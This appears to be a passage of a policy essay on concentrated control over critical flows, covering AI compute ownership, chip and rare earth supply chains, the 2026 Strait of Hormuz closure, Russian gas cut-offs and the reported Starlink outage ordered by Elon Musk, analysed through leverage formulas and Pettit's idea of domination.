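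Amazon also depended on Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the use of 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's chips at two campuses, or 20% to 28% of the computing capacity Amazon owned. Cutting Anthropic off would have been far harder for Amazon than giving up trade with Bulgaria would have been for Germany, because much of Amazon's equipment would have sat idle, at least until it found other customers.

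Use of compute may soon become much more concentrated. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. If they divided that 80% equally, they would contribute 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects concentration sooner. He predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. His forecast assumes that the two companies will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

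Epoch AI's projection has a limit, because as the two developers approach using all of the world's supply, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. A much larger share still seems plausible, because both are raising enough money to outbid smaller users.

The distinction between owners and users may also weaken. In October, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that OpenAI planned to buy Google's chips, and that Anthropic had about $400 billion of compute commitments tied to them. Klein (2026) wrote in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the AI laboratories "are becoming hyperscalers". If they buy chips that Google would otherwise have owned, the concentration index for owners may fall. But no outside owner could cut off a laboratory's access to machines it owns itself, so a lower index could come with weaker outside restraint.

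### Further up the supply chain

A few companies further up the supply chain have much larger market shares than any cloud company. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8%. Taiwan's share has probably fallen since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona, but that move would not necessarily have reduced TSMC's own share.

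Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the world total. Google's own chips made up most of the rest. They account for about three quarters of Google's compute, so Google would be hurt less than its rivals if Nvidia refused to sell to them.

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines, weapons and some data-centre equipment. They are fairly common in the ground but difficult to separate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that in 2024 China mined 60% and refined 91% of the world's rare earths used in magnets, and made 94% of one important class of finished magnets, up from about half in 2005. According to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), China is also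 the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of 70%.

For a foreign buyer of rare earths, the country is the right unit for measuring concentration, because China's government has already shown that it can restrict exports from all of the country's rare earth firms at once. A concentration index calculated by firm would be lower, because China's industry consists of several firms.

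Electricity generation is much more dispersed. China produces about a third of the world's supply, the United States about a seventh and India roughly a fifteenth, which gives an index of around 1,300 by country.

| Link | Largest holder | Share | Points from that share alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Magnet making, 2024 | China | 94% | 8,836 |
| Advanced logic chips, 2019 | Taiwan | 92% | 8,464 |
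| Rare earth refining, 2024 | China | 91% | 8,281 |
| AI chip design, end of 2025 | Nvidia | about 65% | about 4,200 |
| Rare earth mining, 2024 | China | 60% | 3,600 |
| Electricity generation | China | about 33% | about 1,100 |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Google | about 25% | about 625 |

The low figure for electricity is partly misleading, because a data centre in Texas can't buy Chinese power and depends on the local grid. Many companies generate electricity in Texas, but ERCOT alone manages the main grid, and a customer usually has only one set of wires. The index is 10,000 for most homes and offices if it is calculated by connection. A large data centre can reduce its dependence on the grid by building its own power plant, as the operators of the Abilene data centre have partly done.

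A high figure in the table is also weak evidence that the holder could use the technology itself. ASML could delay every advanced chip factory in the world by refusing to deliver its lithography machines, but it couldn't train an AI model with them. Google has a far smaller share of its own link in the supply chain, yet it can use its chips for almost anything. One highly concentrated link can expose a whole supply chain to withholding, while the important links for own use are the ones where somebody can run the finished machines.

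### What a share leaves out

Two suppliers with the same market share can have very different power if one is easier to replace. New rare earth mines take about eight years on average to develop, and the IEA reports that equipment for refining and magnet making can take several years to obtain outside China. Existing and planned capacity outside China would cover about half of the mining the rest of the world needs in 2035, a quarter of the refining and well under a fifth of the magnet making. Even if other countries opened enough mines, they would still have to send much of the ore to China for refining.

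A stockpile shortens the period of harm. The IEA estimates that stockpiling a year's worth of exposed imports would cost countries outside China about $200 million in net operating costs, which is very little compared with the production at risk. Reducing demand makes a stockpile last longer. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan worked with its industry to bring rare earth demand 30% below that year's level. A cut of that size would make a one-year stockpile last about 17 months, which still isn't long enough to open a mine but might be enough to negotiate or to expand an existing plant.

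Holders of a flow may also be unable to act together. If four cloud companies refuse to serve a customer, the fifth can charge that customer a high price, so each has a reason to keep serving it. The companies have many dealings with one another; Meta, for example, has agreed to rent compute from Google. Such contracts could make coordination easier, but they also give each company business to lose. A joint plot among these rivals seems much less likely than a government order that binds them all.

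The number of people whose agreement a holder needs is the hardest thing to measure from outside. If a harmful order needs the cooperation of n people, and each independently refuses with probability p, the chance that everyone cooperates is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, an order that needs three people succeeds 73% of the time, and one that needs twenty succeeds 12% of the time. Real employees don't decide independently, because they watch their colleagues, and a leader can choose loyal staff or dismiss those who object. A founder who controls most of the votes also has less to fear from shareholders. The formula therefore probably overstates the protection that large numbers give, but an order that needs three people is still easier to carry out than one that needs twenty.

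A useful assessment of a holder's control would ask four things:

1. What could the holder do with the flow, and what is its share when counted in the unit that fits that decision?
2. How long would substitution take, and how long would the victims' stocks last?
3. Could the holders act together, or could one authority compel them to?
4. How many people inside the holder would have to agree, and how easily could it replace those who refused?

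Nvidia's GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s and needs about 2.1 kilowatts of power for computing equipment, so Abilene's 824 megawatts would support roughly a million H100-equivalents. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million in July 2026, which makes Abilene's share a little over 2%, or about five points. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026, as it did in 2025, the campus would provide about a seventh of it.

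If Oracle shut OpenAI out of Abilene, OpenAI could move its most urgent work to Microsoft, CoreWeave, Amazon or Google, all of which have agreed to supply it. Replacing the full capacity would take longer. A new campus takes years to build, and Epoch AI noted in May that tight supply had raised rental prices for AI chips by about 30% during the year. Oracle could close this site alone, but cutting OpenAI off from most of its compute would take several rival companies acting together, or an order from the American government.

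OpenAI's own use of the campus looks more worrying, because victims could not protect themselves by switching to another supplier and OpenAI could act without coordinating with another holder. By the earlier estimates for one gigawatt, a site of Abilene's size could run roughly 430,000 to 2.3 million copies of a leading model at once. The main safeguard is the number of people at OpenAI who would have to approve the work, carry it out or keep quiet about it, and outsiders cannot reliably count them.

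## Withholding a flow from others

Other suppliers protect the victims of withholding only if they have spare supply and the victims can hold out until it arrives. Hirschman's 1945 book, which introduced his measure of trade dependence, is also the classic account of how a government can gain power from that delay. He distinguished the supply effect, which is the strength a country draws from the goods it imports, from the influence effect, which is its power over partners that fear losing its trade.

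Hirschman argued that the influence effect depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful its adjustment would be if the trade stopped, and how powerful the people who depend on the trade for their living are. A foreign government can gain influence through those people even if it never threatens anybody. Bulgarian farmers who sold tobacco to Germany had good reason to oppose policies that might offend the German government, and they could press their own ministers to avoid them.

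### The target's loss and the holder's loss

A holder's leverage is the target's loss after substitution, set against the holder's own loss. Suppose a holder withholds q units a day. The target replaces s of them, at an extra cost of c each, and goes without the rest, at a cost of v each in lost production or other harm. If the holder loses H a day through missed sales and retaliation, its leverage is:

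L = [c·s + v·(q − s)] / H

Suppose a country buys 100,000 barrels of oil a day from one supplier, who stops delivering. In the first month, the country replaces 70,000 barrels a day at an extra $20 each, and every barrel it goes without costs its economy $300. The country therefore loses $10.4 million a day. If the supplier loses $3 million a day throughout, its leverage, the ratio of the country's loss to its own, is about 3.5. Six months later, the country is replacing 95,000 barrels a day at an extra $10 each. It now loses about $2.5 million a day, less than the supplier does, and the supplier's leverage has fallen to about 0.8.

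The ratio doesn't measure how much harm each side will accept. A government that believes it is fighting for survival may keep withholding a flow even when the ratio is far below one. The target also has to weigh its loss against the concession demanded, which may be a small tariff or a province.

### Network hubs

Hirschman's examples were mostly pairs of countries, and a country under pressure from one partner can look for another. That is harder when nearly all the possible partners use the same network. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to develop a few dominant hubs, without anyone planning them as instruments of power. A new bank prefers to join the payment network that most other banks already use. Each new user makes the network more useful to the rest, and its best-connected members learn more than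 outsiders do, which attracts more users. A rival network then has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

SWIFT is the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. It had become a larger chokepoint than the one the banks had wanted to avoid, and governments later learned to use it.

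According to Farrell and Newman, a government can exploit a hub by watching what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or by shutting others out (the chokepoint effect). In 1992, SWIFT refused a request for data from an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Iran's negotiators then made relief from the ban a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 limits on uranium enrichment. This is one of the clearer cases in which withholding helped to win a concession, though the ban was only one of many sanctions on Iran.

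A state can use a hub like this only if it has physical or legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies at home that can give the necessary orders. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, so the United States would have struggled to disconnect Iran in 2012 if Europe had firmly opposed the move. Europe's decision-making is fragmented, and it would probably not have acted without American pressure. By 2018 the two disagreed about Iran, but SWIFT still disconnected several Iranian institutions when the United States threatened it with sanctions.

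With the internet, the United States met only part of the second condition. Roughly 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and a large share of the world's data passes through American companies. American agencies could require those companies to supply information. But successive governments had committed themselves to an open internet, and Farrell and Newman found that the country lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. Such limits can change, and they differ from one flow to another. In October 2022 the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A company that runs its own hub, as SpaceX does with the satellite internet service Starlink, may not need a government order to cut users off.

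This use of a network position to gain an advantage over others is called weaponised interdependence. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, warns that people apply the label too freely and observes that the tactic has seldom worked well in energy and transport. Governments are so visibly involved in pipelines and ports that potential customers are wary from the start, whereas few banks saw a threat in a cooperative that standardised their messages. By his account, Russia's attempts to use its pipelines against its neighbours had uneven results. Later events in the world's most important passage for oil have tested his judgement about energy and transport.

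### The Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is a narrow passage between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and almost a fifth of its trade in liquefied natural gas (LNG) went through it in 2025, according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) estimates that oil flows through the strait fell from around 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million from March to May. By June, producers in the Middle East had lost more than 1.3 billion barrels of supply, about twelve days of world consumption.

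Iran did this without owning most of the oil or the ships. According to the Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Iran requires ships to obtain permits and pay fees. *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iran attacks ships it accuses of crossing without permission. Iran met Farrell and Newman's first condition through its ability to attack ships rather than any accepted legal right to license them.

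A threat of this kind can sharply reduce traffic even when few vessels are attacked. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) gives figures from a British naval reporting centre for one week in November, when there were 308 crossings and five security incidents in the strait, or about one incident for every sixty crossings. None of the ships sank, but traffic was still about 65% below normal. Most strikes since early July had hit ships on the southern route, along the coast of Oman, while most vessels that broadcast their position used the Iranian route.

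The United States withheld passage too. Its navy has blockaded Iranian ports since 14 July, and in August the government said the blockade could continue indefinitely. Iran sends the vast majority of its own oil exports through the strait. Iran would lose little and have high leverage if it could close the strait to others and keep exporting, but a blockade raises the H in the formula.

Only part of the lost supply is a result of withholding. Qatar's Ras Laffan plant, the largest LNG plant in the world, has run only partially since an attack on 2 March, and granting a permit would not repair its damaged equipment. Some producers also had to close oil fields because they had nowhere to put the oil.

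### How the world filled the gap

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz. Argus Media's *Oil demand to fall at fastest pace since Covid* (2026) reports that these two countries and Iraq raised exports by routes avoiding the strait from about 4 million barrels a day to 7.2 million. The region's exports were still more than 13 million barrels a day lower than before the war, and world supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March.

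Stocks covered much of the rest. The IEA's member countries must hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports, and on 11 March they agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. On its own, that would have covered a loss of 13 million barrels a day for a month. The countries released it much more slowly, at 2.5 million barrels a day in May.

Luck also helped. Before the war, producers were pumping more oil than the world used, and 8.2 billion barrels were in storage. China had stored enough that it could reduce its crude imports by 40% between February and May with only some cuts in consumption. American exports of crude oil and oil products rose to a record 13.1 million barrels a day. The blockade would have done much more harm, at least in the first months, if less oil had been in storage when it began.

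The IEA warned that the world was running out of such measures when the United States and Iran reached an agreement in June to reopen the strait. The ceasefire then broke down and the attacks resumed. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reports that only a dozen commodity vessels visibly crossed on one weekend in September, but producers were also sending tankers through with their tracking transponders switched off. An American commander credited naval protection and mine clearance for the highest oil shipments in six months, according to *Hormuz oil shipments hit 6-month high, US commander says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The same article reports that drone attacks had stopped a Saudi pipeline that bypasses the strait, which shows that an attacker can also target the alternatives to a blocked route.

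By October the Gulf's crude exports had recovered to 15 million barrels a day, more than 80% of the pre-war level, but exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were still only about half their pre-war level. Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026) puts all oil exports other than liquefied petroleum gas at about 83% of the pre-war average for most of November, when at least 18 crude tankers came under attack. Since the war began, the International Maritime Organization has confirmed 26 deaths and 147 incidents that damaged vessels.

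The shortage itself is part of the reason anyone would sail a tanker through this, because the more effectively a holder withholds a flow, the more others can earn by getting around the obstacle. A very large tanker carries about two million barrels, and the price of physical cargoes at its peak was at least $72 a barrel higher than before the war. That adds more than $144 million to the value of one cargo, which can cover a lot of insurance and danger money.

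### Estimating the effect on prices

A rough estimate of the price rise needs only two numbers:

percentage price rise ≈ percentage of supply lost ÷ elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%. It is low for oil in the short run, because people cannot quickly replace their cars or move closer to work. According to the IEA's *As oil market surplus keeps rising, something's got to give*, oil demand is inelastic, so balancing the market takes large price changes. Economists disagree about the exact figure, so the table uses three values. World supply before the war was about 108 million barrels a day, judging by the figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

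| What counts as the loss | Million barrels a day | Share of world supply | Price rise if elasticity is 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through the strait, March to May | 17.3 | 16% | 320% | 160% | 80% |
| World supply, March | 10.1 | 9.4% | 187% | 94% | 47% |
| World consumption, April to June | 5 | 4.6% | 93% | 46% | 23% |

In early April the price of North Sea Dated, the benchmark for physical cargoes of crude, reached a record $144 a barrel, more than twice its pre-war level. Brent futures, which are contracts for later delivery, peaked in late April at more than 60% above their pre-war level.

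Prices only have to rise enough to make consumers give up what stocks cannot cover, so the fall in consumption is a better figure to use in the formula than the loss of world supply. At an elasticity of 0.1, the loss of supply gives about the right size for the April peak in physical prices, but this match is partly accidental. The fall in consumption implies a rise of 46%, less than either peak. The elasticity may have been lower than 0.1, or buyers may have paid extra in April because they feared worse shortages. The formula also assumes that only price reduces consumption, although governments took steps to save fuel.

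The gap between the first and last rows is more informative than either price. Flow through the strait fell by about 17 million barrels a day, while world consumption was about 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Other routes, other suppliers and stocks made up for roughly 70% of the lost flow.

Prices fell over the summer, but physical crude climbed back to $136 in October when the fighting resumed. By mid-November it was down to about $93. Diesel in Europe still cost nearly $180, about 77% more than before the war, because refineries take longer to replace than crude. According to Schuler, IEA countries planned to release 71 million more barrels from their emergency reserves before March, including 15 million of diesel.

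### From fuel to food

If fuel prices double, a motorist in Germany can still pay, but a family in Sudan can be left without enough to eat, because farmers, mills and lorries all use diesel and poor households spend most of their income on food. Disrupted fertiliser shipments can also cause food shortages, and no international agency holds a 90-day reserve of urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser. The IEA estimates that more than 30% of the world's trade in urea moves through the strait, along with about 20% of the trade in ammonia and phosphate.

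In March, the United Nations World Food Programme forecast that almost 45 million more people could fall into acute hunger during the year if the war lasted past midyear and oil stayed above $100 a barrel (WFP, 2026). They would add to the 318 million people already in acute hunger. Acute hunger here means level three or worse on a five-level scale, where level five is famine. At level three, families skip meals or sell things they need to earn a living.

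In June WFP announced that its scenario was "now unfolding", though by then it described the condition as oil at "around" $100. Its chief economist wrote in *The fifth food mega-shock in 20 years?* (Husain, 2026) that the blockages of fuel and fertiliser were set to push tens of millions more people into acute hunger.

Observers have since counted far fewer people. Massimi's WFP article from later in the year, *What do disruptions in major trade routes mean for food security?*, cites a report that more than 6 million people in three countries were struggling to meet basic food needs because of the conflict. Only some of them had fallen into acute hunger. The report covers only three countries, so it does not refute the forecast, but nobody seems to have published a global count that confirms it either.

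Sudan shows why such a count would be difficult. A basic diet there costs 130% more than in February. *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East* (Fahmy, 2026) describes a United Nations report which found that the price of diesel had more than doubled in a year because of the Middle East conflict, and that the price of sorghum, a staple grain, had also more than doubled. Nearly 19.5 million Sudanese, 41% of the population, faced acute hunger. But Sudan also has a civil war, drought has affected up to 70% of the cropland in one of its main farming states, and foreign governments have cut aid, so many of these people would have been hungry even if the strait had been open.

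Some of the harm has yet to appear. Farmers who could not afford fertiliser this season will have smaller harvests months from now, and Massimi notes that shipping networks have taken four or five months to settle after earlier disruptions. WFP expects up to $727 million in extra costs by mid-2027, which puts its help for 7.3 million people at risk.

WFP's forecast is of hunger, not deaths. If 45 million people fell into acute hunger, slightly more than 2% of them would have to die for deaths to reach a million. That could happen where war also keeps out aid. The evidence so far shows that the closure has seriously harmed millions of people, but nobody has shown that it has killed anywhere near that many.

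### Licences for rare earths

A holder can also withhold a flow by requiring export licences. On 4 April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring them for seven rare earths and for the magnets that contain them. Szczepański (2025) reports in *China's rare-earth export restrictions* that the European Union buys all of its heavy rare earths and 98% of its rare-earth magnets from China. Prices in Europe rose as much as sixfold, and some carmakers had to stop production. European firms had generally kept no stockpiles, although more than 80% of the large ones were within three intermediaries of a Chinese producer.

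Applicants for an export licence must name the end user of the material. Many exporters regard the process as opaque, selective and deliberately slow. A licence office can approve one customer's order and delay another's without announcing an embargo. The Chinese government also learns from the applications which foreign firms need which magnets, possibly including firms that make weapons. Licensing therefore gives it both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe, information about others and the power to cut off their supply.

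In October 2025 China announced much wider controls. They covered five more elements and related technology, and would have applied even to magnets that foreign firms made abroad if the magnets contained as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths. Within a month China suspended these controls for a year as part of a deal with the United States. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that China has extended the pause by two months, into January 2027, while the two governments negotiate. The suspension did not cover the licences from April 2025.

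This looks like a success for China. In the same deal, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. Rare earths were not the only subject of the talks, but the leverage formula may explain why they mattered so much. China earns only a few billion dollars a year from exporting rare earths and magnets, about a thousandth of its total exports, while a missing magnet can idle a car factory worth far more. China can also renew its short suspension of export controls or let it lapse, so it keeps the threat while giving up almost nothing.

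Drezner argues that China weakened its long-run leverage when it restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. Japan did reduce its demand and invest in other sources. But China still refined about 90% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, so even if the 2010 restrictions weakened its leverage, it kept enough to restrict exports again.

### Russian gas in Germany

In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether their economy could survive without that gas. In March, *What if?*, a forecast by the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues, estimated that ending Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5% to 3%. Industry leaders predicted far worse, other economists put the possible loss as high as 12%, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz publicly dismissed the use of such models.

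Much of the disagreement comes down to one number. Suppose gas accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and the country has to manage with 30% less. If every factory needed gas in a fixed proportion to everything else, output would fall by 30%. A standard production formula allows for some flexibility, through an elasticity of substitution σ:

Y = [0.01 × 0.7^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.99]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is output as a share of its earlier level. Output falls by less than 1% when σ is 0.2, by 2.3% when σ is 0.1, which is very little flexibility, and by about 11% when σ is 0.05. Reasonable people looking at the same chemical plants could guess slightly different values of σ and predict either a mild recession or a depression.

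Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany in steps from June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann found that Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from elsewhere and reduced its consumption by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Energy-intensive factories produced much less, but industry as a whole held up, and the country had only a mild recession that winter.

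Moll and Schularick had also worked on the original forecast, so they were reviewing their own prediction, but the basic facts support them. Their critics can point out that the winter was mild, that the government set aside up to €200 billion for relief, and that German output shrank in both 2023 and 2024. High energy prices are one of several reasons for that decline. Russia also cut the flow gradually, after Germany had spent months preparing, and a sudden stop in March might have done more damage.

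The cut-off failed as coercion. Germany kept supporting Ukraine and, the following January, agreed to send it battle tanks. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, lost most of its best market and in 2023 made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

### Does substitution defeat the weapon?

Germany's experience and the Gulf's recovering oil exports both support the hopeful view that markets adapt, and that when a holder withholds a flow, the main effect is that its customers learn to live without it. A forecast of the oil price based only on the loss of traffic in the strait would have been badly wrong.

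But these cases were favourable because many countries produce oil and gas, and other suppliers of both had some to sell. The IEA says the LNG that crosses the Strait of Hormuz has no other route to market, and replacing carmakers' heavy rare-earth magnets would require refineries that have not been built yet. Substitution also works best when only one supply is cut at a time. Germany and its neighbours replaced Russian pipeline gas partly with LNG, and in October 2026 spot gas prices in Europe and Asia were about 2.5 times their 2025 average because a war had interrupted the LNG supply.

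The recorded cases may also make withholding look weaker than it is. A government that expects to lose a dispute will often give way before the holder cuts off the flow, and historians may never learn that there was a threat. Open cut-offs happen mostly when the target has decided it can cope or would rather suffer than accept the demand.

Rich buyers often replace lost supplies by outbidding poor ones. When European countries bought all the LNG they could find in 2022, sellers diverted cargoes from Asia. Pakistan struggled to get any supplier to bid for its contracts, and Bangladesh rationed electricity. Europe's total loss looked manageable partly because people elsewhere bore some of it. Even so, *The Economist* estimated in 2023 that high energy prices had contributed to about 68,000 deaths across Europe during the previous winter, although such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

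The formula for leverage includes only the target's loss, because only the target can grant what the holder wants, but a measure of harm should include everyone's losses. Families in Sudan have no say over American policy towards Iran, so their hunger gives Iran very little leverage, but it is still part of the harm the closure has caused. By mid-August neither the Iranian attacks nor the American blockade had moved the peace talks forward, and both continued into the autumn.

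Winning a concession is also harder than doing damage. The holder has to ask for something the target can bear to give up, the shortage has to hurt the people who decide, and the target has to believe that the flow will return if it complies. A holder that only wants to cause suffering, as in a deliberate famine, can ignore these conditions and wait until the victims' stocks are low. Europe, for example, is going into the winter of 2026 with less gas in storage than it has had at this point for more than a decade.

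## When a firm or one person holds the switch

Iran has to keep attacking ships to keep traffic through the Strait of Hormuz low, and everyone can see the attacks. A company that runs a network can cut off a customer by changing a setting, and the customer may not know for days whether the cutoff was deliberate or a fault. The company can often cut off even equipment the customer owns outright.

### Control after the sale

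The makers of many newer products keep some control over them after the sale, because the products need a subscription, take software updates from the maker, or connect to a server that lets the maker manage them remotely. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle readers after learning that the company selling them did not hold the rights. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it was taken more than a thousand kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked it remotely.

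Most buyers want this connection, which lets the maker repair faults and makes stolen tractors harder to use. But the maker can also use it against a lawful owner. In 2023 security researchers working for a Polish repair workshop reported that trains made by Newag contained software that stopped them from running after they had spent time in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied installing it.

An army can own every satellite terminal it uses and still have no control over the network. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, points out that a satellite connection, unlike a tank or a shell, is a service that somebody has to keep providing.

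### Arbitrary power

Philip Pettit gives the best-known account of what is wrong with this kind of dependence in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that one person dominates another by having arbitrary power over them, meaning the ability to interfere in their choices at will, without having to consider their interests or opinions. This is true even if the power is never used. A slave with a kind master may never receive a cruel order but is still dominated, because the master could give one at any time.

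Not every power to interfere is arbitrary in this sense. The Texas grid operator, for example, must follow published rules when it cuts off large users in an emergency. A satellite company that can slow a customer's connection for any reason, or none, has a power much closer to the master's.

By Pettit's definition, the company dominates its customers if only its good intentions protect them, even if it has never cut off a paying customer and sincerely intends never to do so. The political theorists Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that people lose freedom according to how likely interference is, so the customers of a reliably kind operator have lost almost no freedom. This objection seems right, if incomplete, because a remote possibility of being cut off is surely less bad than a daily threat.

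Nobody can measure the likelihood of misuse from an operator's good record. The operator may change its mind, sell the company, die or come under government pressure. If the chance of misuse is 2% a year, the operator has an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years, but a 33% chance of at least one misuse within twenty. Customers who know this may start trying to please the operator long before it acts against them.

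### The order of September 2022

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, reached Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. By September Ukraine was retaking territory, and its troops used Starlink to talk to commanders, watch video from drones and aim long-range artillery.

In a Reuters investigation published in July 2025, three people familiar with the command said that Musk next told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region that Ukraine was trying to recover. One recalled Nicolls telling colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One person dated the order to 30 September, and the other two said it came around then.

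Drones watching Russian forces lost their connections, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

A hundred terminals were perhaps half a per cent of those in Ukraine at the time. When a holder withholds a flow, the place and timing can matter far more than the amount.

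A SpaceX spokesperson called Reuters' reporting "inaccurate" but did not identify an error, and Musk did not respond to the agency. A few months earlier, he had promised that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals", however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy, as Zadorozhnyy recalls in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence that Musk ordered it. Two named Ukrainians described losing service, one for several hours and the other for several days, while the account of Musk's order comes from three anonymous people. His motive is even less certain. All three believed he feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons, a fear he expressed publicly a few days later.

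People often confuse this episode with one involving Crimea in the same month. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than cutting off soldiers who are relying on it in battle.

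### Could the order be right and the power still wrong?

The fear was reasonable. On 21 September 2022 President Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if he judged Russia's territorial integrity to be at risk, and a former White House staffer told Reuters that some senior American officials shared Musk's concern. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons that autumn. A delay at one town could have been worth the military setback if it had made nuclear war even slightly less likely.

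But it is hard to see how the outage would have stopped Russia from using nuclear weapons. Ukraine took Kherson about six weeks later, so the outage only delayed the event that Musk reportedly feared. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although that doesn't prove the danger was small.

Musk was badly placed to make the decision alone, even if it was sound. According to the former staffer, he had to ask American officials where and how Ukraine was using his service. The soldiers got no warning, and Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon in a panic learned little about the cause. A government with the same fear could also have decided wrongly, but it could have pressed Ukraine to halt the advance, offered something in return, and answered to a legislature afterwards. Fortune (2023) quotes Senator Jack Reed's objection that neither Musk "nor any private citizen" can have the last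 word on American national security.

SpaceX can fairly reply that a supplier should be free to refuse to take part in attacks. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2023 that the company had never intended Starlink for offensive use. But a company can exercise that freedom by publishing its terms before an army comes to depend on the service. If it changes the terms during an operation, the customer has no chance to find another supplier.

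Ukraine's behaviour afterwards fits Pettit's account well. Its government worked to charm Musk, according to Reuters, and in November 2022 the minister responsible for the service publicly expressed trust in it. The government had to avoid offending him for obvious military reasons.

### Ukraine's dependence since then

By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals. Poland had bought about half of them and was paying for their subscriptions, and the Pentagon had a $537 million agreement for satellite communications in Ukraine. These payments did not give the funders control of the network. Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off".

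The Pentagon increasingly uses Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments, which runs on the same satellites. One purpose was to give the military a communications system that the government controlled.

Early in 2026 Ukraine benefited from SpaceX's power over Starlink. Russian units had been fitting smuggled terminals to drones. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), SpaceX responded with the first limits on how fast a terminal could move and stay connected, while Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield. SpaceX also agreed with Ukraine to deactivate terminals not registered with Ukrainian systems (Kolomychenko, 2026). The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, though other factors may have contributed.

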